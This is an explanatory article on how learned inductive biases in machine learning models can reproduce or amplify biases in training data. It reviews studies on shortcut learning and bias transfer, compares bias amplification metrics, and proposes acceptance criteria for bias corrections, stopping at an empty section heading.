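# How learned inductive biases can amplify undesirable biases in training data

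## What a learned inductive bias is and how it can worsen a bias in the data

In machine learning, an inductive bias is a learner's preference for some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. Designers build some of these preferences into a model's architecture, the fixed layout of its parts. A model acquires others, called learned inductive biases, from earlier training. These help a broadly trained model learn a new task from a few examples, but they can also help it learn a pattern it shouldn't learn.

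Such a pattern is an undesirable bias if the model should not use it, either because it fails outside the training data or because using it harms people. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) cites a pneumonia classifier for X-rays that worked only on images from certain hospitals. A model may reproduce a bias at the strength it has in the data, or it may amplify it, which means that the model's predictions tie a group or a feature to an outcome more strongly than the data do.

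### Why every learner has an inductive bias

Suppose a model sees a green cube named "dax" and a yellow sphere named "fep", and must then name a yellow cube. The rules "cubes are daxes" and "green things are daxes" both fit the two examples but give opposite answers. More examples would rule out one or the other, but there would always be other rules that fit the data and disagree on new cases. As Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Which Features Matter*, any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many functions.

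In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner needs bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in Waters and Honenberger, 2025, *AI Biases as Asymmetries*). Without such a basis, a learner could only repeat the cases it had already seen. Waters and Honenberger add that this argument does not favour any particular bias, since at least one of the rules that fit the data gets every new case wrong.

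"Bias" has two other common meanings. Statistical bias is systematic error, where predictions miss the truth in a consistent way. Social bias is unequal treatment of people from different groups. An inductive bias doesn't have to involve either. For example, a preference for shape over colour treats no one unfairly, and it lowers error when shape determines the label. Even a slightly wrong preference can help when data are scarce or noisy. It keeps the model from following random variation, and it may add less systematic error than the random error it removes. But an inductive bias produces a social bias when it leads a model to a rule that depends on gender or race.

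### How a model learns what to expect

Children who learn a new word for an object tend to extend it to things of the same shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, measured how much training a small network needs to develop the same preference. They represented each object as a string of 60 bits, 20 each for shape, colour and texture, and shape alone determined the name the network learned for it. They then tested the network on an object with a new shape, colour and texture, and three others that each matched it in one of these attributes. They took the network's choice to be whichever of the three produced internal activity most similar to that of the first object.

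An untrained network chose the shape match 35% of the time, about chance level. After training on only 12 examples, 3 from each of 4 categories, it chose the shape match 80% of the time for objects that weren't in its training data.

Networks can also learn a colour bias. When Feinman and Lake gave an image-reading network names that followed colour, it passed their 70% threshold for colour bias after 6 images, whereas shape bias took 48. They attribute the difference to the simplicity of colour, which a network can read from a single pixel. Their training sets were artificially clean, though, so the counts are weak evidence about natural data. An earlier network that they cite, trained on roughly 1,000 categories of photographs with 1,200 images each, reached only 68% on a test with just shape and colour. A shape bias can also come from the training images as well as from names. *Adopting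 a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a shape bias in models whose training images imitated an infant's developing eyesight, and the change in contrast sensitivity was sufficient by itself.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) gives a theory of why learning an inductive bias helps. The learner is given many related tasks and looks for one set of features that works for all of them. The bound on the number of examples it needs per task scales as a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures the complexity of the feature sets it must choose among. If a = 10 and b = 1,000, and we ignore constant factors, a learner with one task needs 1,010 examples, while a learner with 100 tasks needs 20 per task. The features also carry over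 to new tasks from the same environment, but the theory gives no guarantee for tasks where the old features are misleading.

Large models acquire preferences in pre-training, the initial training on broad data, and carry them into fine-tuning, the later training on a specific task. Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They then fine-tuned each version on sentences where a grammatical feature and a surface feature, such as the presence of the word "the", predicted the label equally well. Models with little pre-training could represent the grammatical features but still relied on the surface ones. Only the public version of RoBERTa, pre-trained on about 30 billion words, preferred the grammatical features with some regularity. A model can therefore represent the right feature without using it. Whether a feature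 is represented is separate from its extractability, which is how easily it can be read from the model's internal representation.

The dax and fep question comes from a test of this sort on newer models. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that read both pictures and text by giving them a few ambiguous examples in the prompt. On average the models relied on shape, and in most of the tasks they did so more strongly for pictures than for descriptions. Mentioning colour first in the text made them rely more on colour. The size of these effects, and sometimes their direction, varied from model to model.

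### A worked example with a prior

Bayesian statistics represents a learned preference as a prior, which is the probability that a learner gives a rule before it sees the new data. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) describes learning an inductive bias as using many tasks to find out which of several priors is the true one.

Take a feature s and two rules about it. Rule A says that s always means label 1. Rule B says that s is irrelevant and that label 1 has probability 0.5. An example with s and label 1 has probability 1 under A and 0.5 under B, so each one doubles the odds of A:

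odds of A after n confirming examples = prior odds × 2ⁿ

A learner that starts with odds of 1:1000 on A needs about 10 confirming examples to reach even odds, since each example doubles the odds and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If earlier training has raised the starting odds to 1:8, the learner needs only 3. It needs 7 fewer examples even if A is false, because the formula does not depend on whether A is true.

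The drawback appears when A is false. If s is irrelevant, 3 examples with s will all have label 1 by chance about one time in 8, and 10 examples will about one time in 1,000. Real data contain many irrelevant features. Suppose there are 100, independent of each other, and each appears in just enough examples to bring a rule to even odds if every label is 1, which is 3 examples for the learner at 1:8 and 10 for the learner at 1:1000. On average, the learner at 1:8 would bring 12 or 13 accidental rules to even odds, and the learner at 1:1000 would bring about 0.1.

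Real regularities have exceptions, so let A predict label 1 with probability 0.9. A confirming example now multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and an example with the other label multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Prior odds of A | Confirmations to reach even odds if A always gives label 1 | Chance of that run if s is irrelevant | Unbroken confirmations needed if A gives label 1 with probability 0.9 |
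|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1000 | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 12 |
| 1:8 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 4 |

One exception refutes the rule under the strict version of A, but under the looser version three further confirmations more than make up for it. If both learners see 7 confirmations and 1 exception, the one that started with odds of 1:8 gives A a probability of about 60%, and the one that started with odds of 1:1000 gives it about 1%.

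More data can undo the head start, but only for some patterns. If s is irrelevant, confirmations and exceptions arrive equally often and each pair multiplies the odds by 0.36, so the first learner's 125-fold advantage is gone after about ten examples. A regularity that runs through the whole dataset, like the hospital in the X-ray case, does not fade, because every further batch from the same source confirms it. Earlier training can also help the model by raising the odds of the correct rule, so that a few informative examples are enough to establish it.

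### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", so the correct label is "entailment". The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" contains all the same words but does not imply that hypothesis. The relation between the meanings is the core feature, the property of the input that determines the correct label. Word overlap is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A pair with full overlap and no entailment is a counterexample, or minority example, because the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

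In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, and counted the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of these, 2,158 supported the rule "overlap means entailment" and 261 contradicted it, so 89% had the label "entailment". The 261 are weaker evidence against the rule than they look, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"). A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

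A model that reproduces this bias labels about 89% of overlapping pairs from the same source as entailment. Both a perfectly accurate model and one that guesses entailment at that rate would do this. A model that treats overlap as sufficient for entailment labels all of these pairs as entailment, which exaggerates the association by about 11 percentage points.

To see which rule models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built a test from sentence templates in which half of the overlapping pairs were entailed. Three models trained only on MNLI were right on 96% to 99% of the entailed pairs and on 1% or 2% of the others. BERT, a language model with extensive pre-training, did better:

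| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 99% | 1% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 98% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 96% | 2% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 16% |

The problem doesn't show in overall accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst. For BERT, this is 16%, on overlapping pairs.

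These results show reliance on overlap more directly than they show amplification, because the template sentences do not come from the training distribution. If the models made the same errors on pairs with MNLI's mix of labels, BERT would label 94% of them entailment and DA 99%, compared with 89% in the data. Natural pairs may well be easier than the template pairs, so the gap is only a rough guide to amplification.

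Crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others, without the models' lopsided errors, so the difficulty of the sentences alone does not explain the models' failure. BERT did not lack the grammar either. Earlier work had found that it does well on tasks that require it to tell subject from object, yet it scored 0% when the two changed places. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training set gave too little signal about how to use that knowledge. They could not rule out that pre-training explains BERT's lead over the other three models. If it does, a learned inductive bias gave BERT some protection.

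The problem has persisted since 2019. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of about 10% on the non-entailed overlapping pairs for a BERT model with ordinary training, though the spread is slightly larger than the mean. The pattern also appears in *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, where entailed pairs still have the highest word overlap after filtering designed to reduce it (0.41, against 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs).

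### Three routes from a preference to a worse bias

A learned inductive bias can worsen a bias in the data in three ways. A neutral preference can reduce the evidence a model needs to learn an accidental pattern. A preference can also make the group easier to recognise than the correct class. Finally, the model may have learned the preference itself from biased data.

*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network trained to favour rules with short logical descriptions, a preference that has nothing to do with people or groups. But "this word means label 1" and "this gender means label 1" are both very short rules, so a learner of this kind starts out giving each a higher probability than a correct rule that takes longer to state.

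The best evidence that ease of recognition affects amplification is a controlled experiment by Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They divided images into two artificial groups by inverting some of them, and made inversion more common in one class than in the other. A network can detect inversion far more easily than it can recognise the object. Early in training, the networks strongly amplified the link between group and class, and were soon accurate on images that fitted the link but poor on those that didn't. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that inversion was the class and the object was the group, the early predictions showed a weaker link than the data. In a further test, they blended a "class image" with a "group image", and amplification appeared as the group image came to dominate the blend.

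When inversion carried no information about the class, the networks did not amplify any bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) points out that this is true by definition, since amplification requires a bias in the data, and that a model can still serve groups unequally without one. Hall and colleagues show that relative ease matters, but they did not vary earlier training, so how far pre-training changes relative ease remains open. Feinman and Lake's results suggest that pre-training can change it, since training on 24 examples made one of their networks far more sensitive to shape than to colour.

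Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) warned in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* that the third route, a preference learned from biased data, can arise in meta-learning, which is training on many tasks so that a model learns a new task from few examples. A "base learner" produces a model from those few examples, called the support set. They observed that the earlier tasks shape the base learner, so bias in those tasks can enter the training procedure and lead to biased results even from an unbiased support set. They added that this bias may be hard to detect because it arises before the model makes any prediction. They made this argument in a broader impact statement; their experiments tested meta-augmentation as a remedy for overfitting and did not measure social bias.

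Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested the same worry for ordinary fine-tuning. They pre-trained a network on faces in which old men and young women were over-represented, then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced for age. The network still tended to classify men as old and women as young. It amplified the bias relative to the balanced data, which had none, but inherited it from the pre-training data, so claims of amplification need to state which dataset is the baseline.

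Salman and colleagues explain the persistence with a linear model. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes such a model only along directions that occur in the new data, so the weight of a feature that never occurs there stays the same. They also added a yellow square to some dog images in the pre-training set, and the fine-tuned networks remained sensitive to the square although the new images had none. Adding the square evenly across the new classes removed the effect when fine-tuning could change every layer, but not fully when it could change only the last one. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, likewise found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, and that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with a negligible loss of performance.

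## Measuring whether a model is more biased than its training data

To test whether a model amplifies a bias, an investigator chooses a group and an outcome, such as women and cooking, and computes how strongly the two are associated in the labels. The investigator then computes the same quantity from the model's predictions on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and subtracts the first figure from the second. A positive difference means the model amplifies the bias.

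Researchers have defined bias amplification in several ways, and the definitions can give different answers even about whether a model has increased or reduced the bias. For example, suppose 30% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 are truly positive, and a model predicts positive for 20% and 80%. The gap between the groups has grown from 40 percentage points to 60, so a good measure should have a positive value, indicating amplification.

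### Counting who appears with each outcome

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label photographs with an activity and with the person doing it. Their bias score for a group is its share of the images that show the outcome:

bias score = images with the outcome and the group ÷ images with the outcome and any group

Women were the cooks in 66% of the training images of cooking and 84% of the model's predictions, so the amplification is 0.18. The paper's abstract reports the same result as the women's share minus the men's, which grows from 33% to 68%.

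Zhao and colleagues pair each outcome with the group that makes up more than half of it (more than 1/n if there are n groups), then average the changes in score. The mean was 0.050 over 212 activities, and 0.036 over 66 kinds of object in a second dataset. The changes varied widely between activities. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, but the male share of "serving" fell from 40% to 12%.

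The measure compares the model's predictions on the test images with the training labels, so the test images don't need labels. But it relies on the training and test images having the same distribution, and it can't show which predictions were wrong.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found cases where the measure gives the wrong result. One cause is unequal group sizes. Suppose group 1 has 900 people, of whom 270 are actually positive, and group 2 has 100, of whom 70 are. Group 2's positive rate is more than twice as high (70% against 30%), but the measure treats the outcome as biased toward group 1 because that group has 79% of the positives. If the model predicts 180 positives in group 1 and 80 in group 2, group 1's share drops to 69% and the measure comes out at −0.10, a reduction in bias, even though the gap between the two groups' positive rates has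 grown from 40 to 60 percentage points.

The same thing happened with ovens in COCO, the set of everyday photographs that Zhao and colleagues used for objects. Men appear in 56% of the oven images but make up about 71% of the people in the dataset, so women are overrepresented in the oven images. The model associated ovens with women even more strongly than the data did, and the measure was again −0.10.

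The score also depends on which group the errors fall in. Suppose 40 of 50 people in the first group are positive and 10 of 50 in the second. A model that misses all 10 positives in the second group scores 0.2, while a model that wrongly labels all 10 negatives in the first group as positive scores 0.033, even though each makes ten errors and widens the gap between the groups' positive rates by 20 percentage points.

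Finally, the measure cannot separate errors about the outcome from errors about the group. The male share of keyboard images rose from 70% to 83% because the model labelled people at keyboards as men too often (78%, against 70%). The same rise could suggest that the model guessed "keyboard" whenever it detected a man, but it predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men (0.20% of them, against a true 0.32%). Trying to correct the object detector would therefore have targeted the wrong part of the model.

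### A measure with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky therefore compute two numbers. One covers the influence of the group on the predicted outcome, written A→T for "attribute to task", and the other covers the influence of the outcome on the predicted group, T→A. For each pair of a group and an outcome, the change is:

- for A→T: Δ = P(predicted outcome | true group) − P(true outcome | true group)
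- for T→A: Δ = P(predicted group | true outcome) − P(true group | true outcome)

Each change Δ gets a sign s, which is +1 if the group and the outcome occur together in the data more often than they would by chance (P(group and outcome) > P(group) × P(outcome)) and −1 otherwise. Bias amplification is the average of s × Δ over all group–outcome pairs.

| Group | Truly positive | Predicted positive | Δ | s | s × Δ |
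|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | +0.10 | +1 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.10, whatever the sizes of the groups. The two models with ten errors each now get the same score, also 0.10.

Wang and Russakovsky tested whether the two directions of amplification can be separated by training models to predict objects and gender from photographs in which the people were partly or completely masked. With less of the person visible, gender should have less influence on the predicted object, and A→T fell from 0.0009 without masks to −0.0042 with partial masks and −0.0051 with complete masks. The models had to guess gender from the surroundings instead, so T→A rose from 0.027 to 0.043 and 0.049. Zhao and colleagues' measure also rose, so it did not show the fall in A→T. The intervals for partial and complete masks overlapped, so only the contrast with the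 unmasked images is secure.

T→A amplification matters only if the model predicts a person's group, and Wang and Russakovsky argue that models seldom should. A captioning model that writes "person" instead of "man" or "woman" has no T→A amplification of gender.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form of the same idea to study automated scoring of science answers written by students who are still learning English. It takes the gap between groups in the rate of predicted high scores and subtracts the corresponding gap in human raters' scores. It does not average over groups, so the example comes out at 0.20 instead of 0.10.

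*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compares groups by a ratio, called the disparate impact ratio, on data from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It reports that a logistic regression model amplified the racial disparity in the dataset by 20.58%. A percentage like this is not comparable with an amplification of 0.05 or 0.10, as the example shows:

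| Measure | In the labels | In the predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, groups of equal size | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, groups of 900 and 100 | 0.79 | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| Wang and Russakovsky, A→T | 30% and 70% | 20% and 80% | +0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues, change in gap | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Ratio of the lower rate to the higher | 0.43 | 0.25 | 42% lower |

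When a rate is low, a small change in percentage points can hide a large error. In Wang and colleagues' data, only 3.76% of the English learners' answers had high scores, or about 38 in every 1,000. A model that missed ten of those 38 would lower the rate by only one percentage point, but it would give lower scores to about a quarter of the answers that deserved high ones.

### Why zero does not mean unbiased

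An amplification of zero means the predictions are as biased as the labels. A model that predicts 30% and 70% in the example scores zero and keeps the whole 40-point gap. A negative score means the model has weakened the association, though some of it may remain.

A model with an amplification score of zero can also be inaccurate. Wang and colleagues show that a group's predicted rate differs from its true rate by its false positives minus its false negatives, both as shares of the group. A model could miss every actual positive in group 1 (30% of the group) and select another 30% who are negative. These errors cancel, so the group adds nothing to the amplification score, even though the model is wrong about 60% of its members.

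When a dataset is balanced, the directional measure can miss bias that a model brings from pre-training. *DPA* (2024) simulated many combinations of dataset and model, and found that the measure stayed at zero whenever the dataset was balanced, however biased the model was. When group and outcome are independent in the data, the sign s is −1 for both groups, so a fall of 10 points in one and a rise of 10 in the other cancel. The network that Salman and colleagues retrained on balanced faces could therefore score zero despite the bias it kept. The raw rates for each group reveal such a bias, so researchers should report them alongside any amplification score.

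The more biased the training data is, the less room a model has to amplify the bias, so a low amplification score on very biased data doesn't show that the model tends not to amplify bias. Hall and colleagues found no amplification on a clothing dataset in which the group completely determined the class, because the association was already as strong as it could be. The overlap bias in MNLI, at 89%, also leaves little room for amplification.

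### Comparing errors between groups

Many fairness measures ignore the association in the data and compare how often the model is wrong about each group, so they can show a problem even when amplification is zero. When Wang and Russakovsky examined the COMPAS tool's own scores, amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off. But at all realistic cut-offs, the false positive rate, which is how often the tool rates people who don't go on to reoffend as high risk, differed greatly between two racial groups. This doesn't contradict the 20.58% figure, which comes from a newly trained model and a different measure.

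The gap in error rates between groups can be the same whether a model weakens a bias in its training data or amplifies it. Suppose that 75% of the women in a set of photographs are painting, and that a model is always right about men. If it labels 65% of the women as painting, and all its errors are missed painters, its accuracy on women is 90%. If it labels 85% as painting, and all its errors are false alarms, its accuracy is also 90%. The accuracy gap between men and women is 10 points in both cases, but the model has weakened the link between women and painting in the first case and strengthened it in the second.

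*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* uses "amplification" for something else again. It compares one joint model, trained on both groups, with two separate models, each trained and tested on one group:

ratio = error gap between groups for the joint model ÷ error gap between the separate models

If separate models for two groups have errors of 10% and 15%, and a joint model has errors of 12% and 20% on those groups, the gap grows from 5 to 8 percentage points and the ratio is 8/5 = 1.6. A ratio of 1 means no amplification. The ratio helps in deciding whether to pool the groups, but it does not measure whether predictions exaggerate an association in the labels. It can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size and there is no spurious correlation.

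The ratio can also fall below 1 for a reason that has little to do with fairness. In a test with red and green handwritten digits, the researchers flipped 5% of the red training labels and 25% of the green ones. The model trained only on green digits learned poorly from its noisy labels. The joint model also learned from the red digits and did about equally well on both colours, so the ratio dropped. When the separate models have nearly equal errors, the denominator is close to zero, and even a small gap in the joint model gives a huge ratio. The two gaps are easier to interpret separately than as a ratio.

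### Random seeds and cut-offs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other random choices, can have the same accuracy but quite different biases. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points across runs on held-out speech from the training source, but by 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, that share varied by 4.68 points. The usual confidence interval, calculated by resampling the test recordings of a single run, was only 1.76 points wide.

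Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the model compressed the audio. In a balanced comparison, the random seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90%. More varied training data reduced the seed's influence. That influence therefore depends on the groups and the data, so each project has to make its own estimate.

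Ginjala and colleagues' rule is that the difference between two single runs should exceed 2.77σ, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. The factor is 1.96 × √2 because the difference between two runs varies more than either run alone. With σ = 0.108 for the ethnicity gap, two systems must differ by more than 0.30. Ginjala and colleagues caution that six runs are enough to estimate such thresholds only to an order of magnitude. They measured a gap in error rates, but Wang and Russakovsky report similar instability for bias amplification. Across five runs each, three image networks ranked consistently by precision, but their intervals for bias amplification overlapped. Of the 48 fairness papers Wang and Russakovsky surveyed, 25 gave no error bars.

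Cut-offs can create amplification where the underlying probabilities have none. Suppose a model's only input is a person's group. It gives everyone in group 1 a 30% probability of being positive and everyone in group 2 a 70% probability, which matches the data exactly. With a cut-off at 50%, the model predicts that nobody in group 1 is positive and everyone in group 2 is, and amplification rises from 0 to 0.30. Reporting each group's mean probability alongside the hard predictions shows how much of the amplification comes from the cut-off.

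Sometimes changing the cut-off is enough to fix amplification. The COCO model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the overall rate matched, and amplification on Zhao and colleagues' measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own correction, which constrains the predictions, had reduced it to 0.021. But matching the overall rate does not always help. In the 30% and 70% case with groups of equal size, a cut-off at 50% already selects the right total number of people, but they all come from group 2.

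### Biased labels and the choice of baseline

Amplification measures treat the labels as the truth, so a model that matches every label always scores zero. This is reasonable when the labels record objects such as ovens and keyboards. It is less reasonable for reoffending, where the labels typically come from arrest records and reflect where the police looked as well as what people did. A model that matches such labels reproduces their bias, so a score of zero does not show that the model is unbiased.

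Some tasks have no true labels, so the investigator has to choose a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns and occupations in sentences, and measured the same outputs against several baselines. The influence of occupation on the predicted pronoun was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to counts from Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics. The model favoured "he" overall, but relative to the labour statistics this amplified the bias for some occupations and reduced it for others, and the average hid that difference.

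Measuring bias in free text also requires choosing software to turn each sentence into something countable. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that LIC, a metric for image captions, gives inconsistent scores depending on which program encodes the sentences.

### When the test inputs differ from the training data

Everything so far assumes that the model's inputs at test time resemble its training data. Image generators often break this assumption. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which was trained on captioned images and generates images from written prompts. For 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in training images whose captions mention the occupation with the share in generated images. They measured amplification as how much further from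 50% the share of women was in the generated images than in the training images, leaving out occupations where the direction of the bias changed. By this measure, the model amplified bias by 12.57 percentage points on average.

Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing images generated from prompts that don't mention gender with training images whose captions often do. The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mention gender, while 59.5% of the training captions do. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the female mechanics had a caption that gave their gender, compared with 30% of the male ones. The model showed women in 10% of its images of engineers, the same share as in training images of engineers whose captions didn't give a gender. Across all training images of engineers, 25% showed women, so using them as the baseline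 makes the model look as if it strongly amplifies the bias.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without words for gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without words for gender | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

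The last figure somewhat understates amplification, because when a caption says "female mechanic", the model only has to follow instructions, which it did 98% of the time. When the prompts were captions that don't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points. After the strictest matching of captions to the original prompts, amplification was still statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompt wordings. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that differences between captions and prompts explain much of the apparent amplification, with the rest still unexplained.

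In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) accept the argument about captions but add that bias also depends on two settings used to generate an image. These are the number of drawing steps and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt or class label. They varied these settings while keeping the trained models fixed. With a low guidance scale and few steps, the images were less biased than the training data, and with a high guidance scale they were more biased. In Stable Diffusion, the male share of portraits of lawyers ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the male share of lawyer portraits in the training data, so these figures show that the bias changed but not whether the model amplified it.

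*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies image generators that use no prompts or guidance. The generators were trained on celebrity faces and on clothes, and the same classifier labeled real and generated images. For clear-cut attributes, the share of images with the attribute differed between real and generated images by less than one percentage point on average. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, it differed by 3 to 5 points, because many images sit close to the classifier's cut-off and a small shift can change their label. The measure ignores the direction of a change, so it counts reductions in bias as well as amplification. Still, such small shifts are consistent with the view that prompts and settings account for much of the amplification that earlier studies attributed to the model.

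The same lesson applies to language models. To compare a chatbot's answers with its training text, an investigator needs to use prompts that resemble passages in that text and the sampling settings that users will have.

### Why better accuracy on new data is not enough

Researchers often test a model on another dataset for the same task to check whether it has stopped relying on a spurious feature. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can mislead. It examines models that find the answer to a question in a passage, and seven shortcuts they might use, such as picking words that appear near words from the question.

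For each shortcut, the study split the test questions into those where the shortcut helps and those where it doesn't, then compared the model's accuracy on the two groups. It resampled each group 100 times to get a 95% interval for accuracy, and counted only the gap between the nearer ends of the two intervals to avoid counting chance differences.

One training method lowers the model's confidence on examples that a shortcut can solve. When aimed at the word-distance shortcut, it raised the score on three other datasets by 2.8 points on average, but reliance on the shortcut also rose, by 1.1 points. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs, so the 1.1-point rise is weak evidence by itself. There is better support for the explanation, which is that using a shortcut improves a model's score on a new dataset that contains the same shortcut. Every shortcut that models learned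 from the original dataset also turned up in a model trained on at least one of the others, and a model trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, relied on all of them more heavily.

Conversely, the method that most reduced average reliance on the named feature lost 5.3 points on the other datasets. An investigator therefore needs to measure both accuracy on new data and reliance on that feature.

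Mikula and colleagues report accuracy on the harder half as well as the gap between the halves, since the gap can shrink merely because the model got worse on the easier half. They also measure the gap for human annotators. People do worse on questions with long answers, so a model that shows the same gap there may not be using a shortcut.

### Acceptance criteria

With so many measures, cut-offs and checkpoints available, someone who chooses among them after the fact can make almost any correction look successful. Ginjala and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their main measure and group before they saw any results, along with the conditions under which they would keep them. They then reported the groups where the result went the other way. A team that wants to correct a biased model can do the same by writing down, before it tries anything:

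1. The group, the outcome, the measure and the baseline dataset (for a fine-tuned model, either the fine-tuning data or the pre-training data). The raw rates for each group go in the report in either case.
2. How to choose the cut-off and the checkpoint, using validation data only. Hall and colleagues found that amplification can vary greatly in the course of training, so a free choice of checkpoint is a free choice of result.
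3. The number of training runs and the smallest change that counts. With k runs before the correction and k after, the 2.77σ rule becomes roughly 2.77σ/√k. If σ is 0.02, single runs must differ by about 0.055, and averages of five runs by about 0.025. A σ estimated from a handful of runs calls for a wider margin.
4. The lowest acceptable performance for each group, including worst-group accuracy, so that the gap cannot close only because the better-served group got worse.
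5. A test of reliance on the spurious feature, with counterexamples that played no part in the correction, and a human baseline if the counterexamples may be harder for people too.

For the model that predicts 20% and 80%, with σ = 0.02, the team might set three requirements. Mean amplification over five runs must fall from 0.10 to 0.03 or less. Recall must drop by no more than one percentage point in either group. Accuracy on counterexamples must rise by more than the variation between seeds. If amplification falls but accuracy on counterexamples doesn't improve, the correction has failed, because the model may have changed how often it predicts each outcome without changing what it relies on.

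## Why trained classifiers exaggerate a bias

Maximizing accuracy sometimes requires amplifying a bias. When the features contain little information about the label, a model that must give a single answer makes the fewest errors by choosing the more common class almost every time. Amplification can also come from the way a model is trained, and removing this kind can make the model more accurate. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) separates the two kinds for binary classifiers.

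### Over-prediction that accuracy requires

Suppose the features follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread in both classes, and are independent of one another within each class. Let p be the share of positives, and D the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. Leino and colleagues prove that the most accurate classifier possible predicts "positive" for this share of cases:

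share = 1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If 75% of cases are positive and the class means are 0.5 apart, β is −2.20 and the formula gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.026 − 0.75 × 0.007 = 0.988. The best classifier therefore predicts "positive" about 99% of the time. The excess shrinks as the classes move apart:

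| Distance between class means | Truly positive | Predicted positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 98.8% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 75% | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 75.9% | 94.5% |

At a distance of 0.5, the best classifier barely beats a rule that always predicts "positive", which is right 75% of the time. Moving the cut-off until the model predicts "positive" in 75% of cases would lower its accuracy to about 69%. As in the earlier cut-off example, the excess appears only in the model's hard predictions, and its probabilities still average 75%. When the two classes are equally common, the formula gives no excess at any distance.

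Leino and colleagues compared the formula with a simple classifier of this type on four real datasets. On diabetes data with a 66% majority class, the formula gives an excess of about 9 percentage points, and they measured 8. On drug consumption data with a 78% majority class, it gives about 16, and they measured 12. But the classifier trained on the drug data was right only 75.6% of the time, less often than a rule that always picks the majority class, so its excess was not simply a result of maximizing accuracy.

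### When over-prediction becomes a disparity between groups

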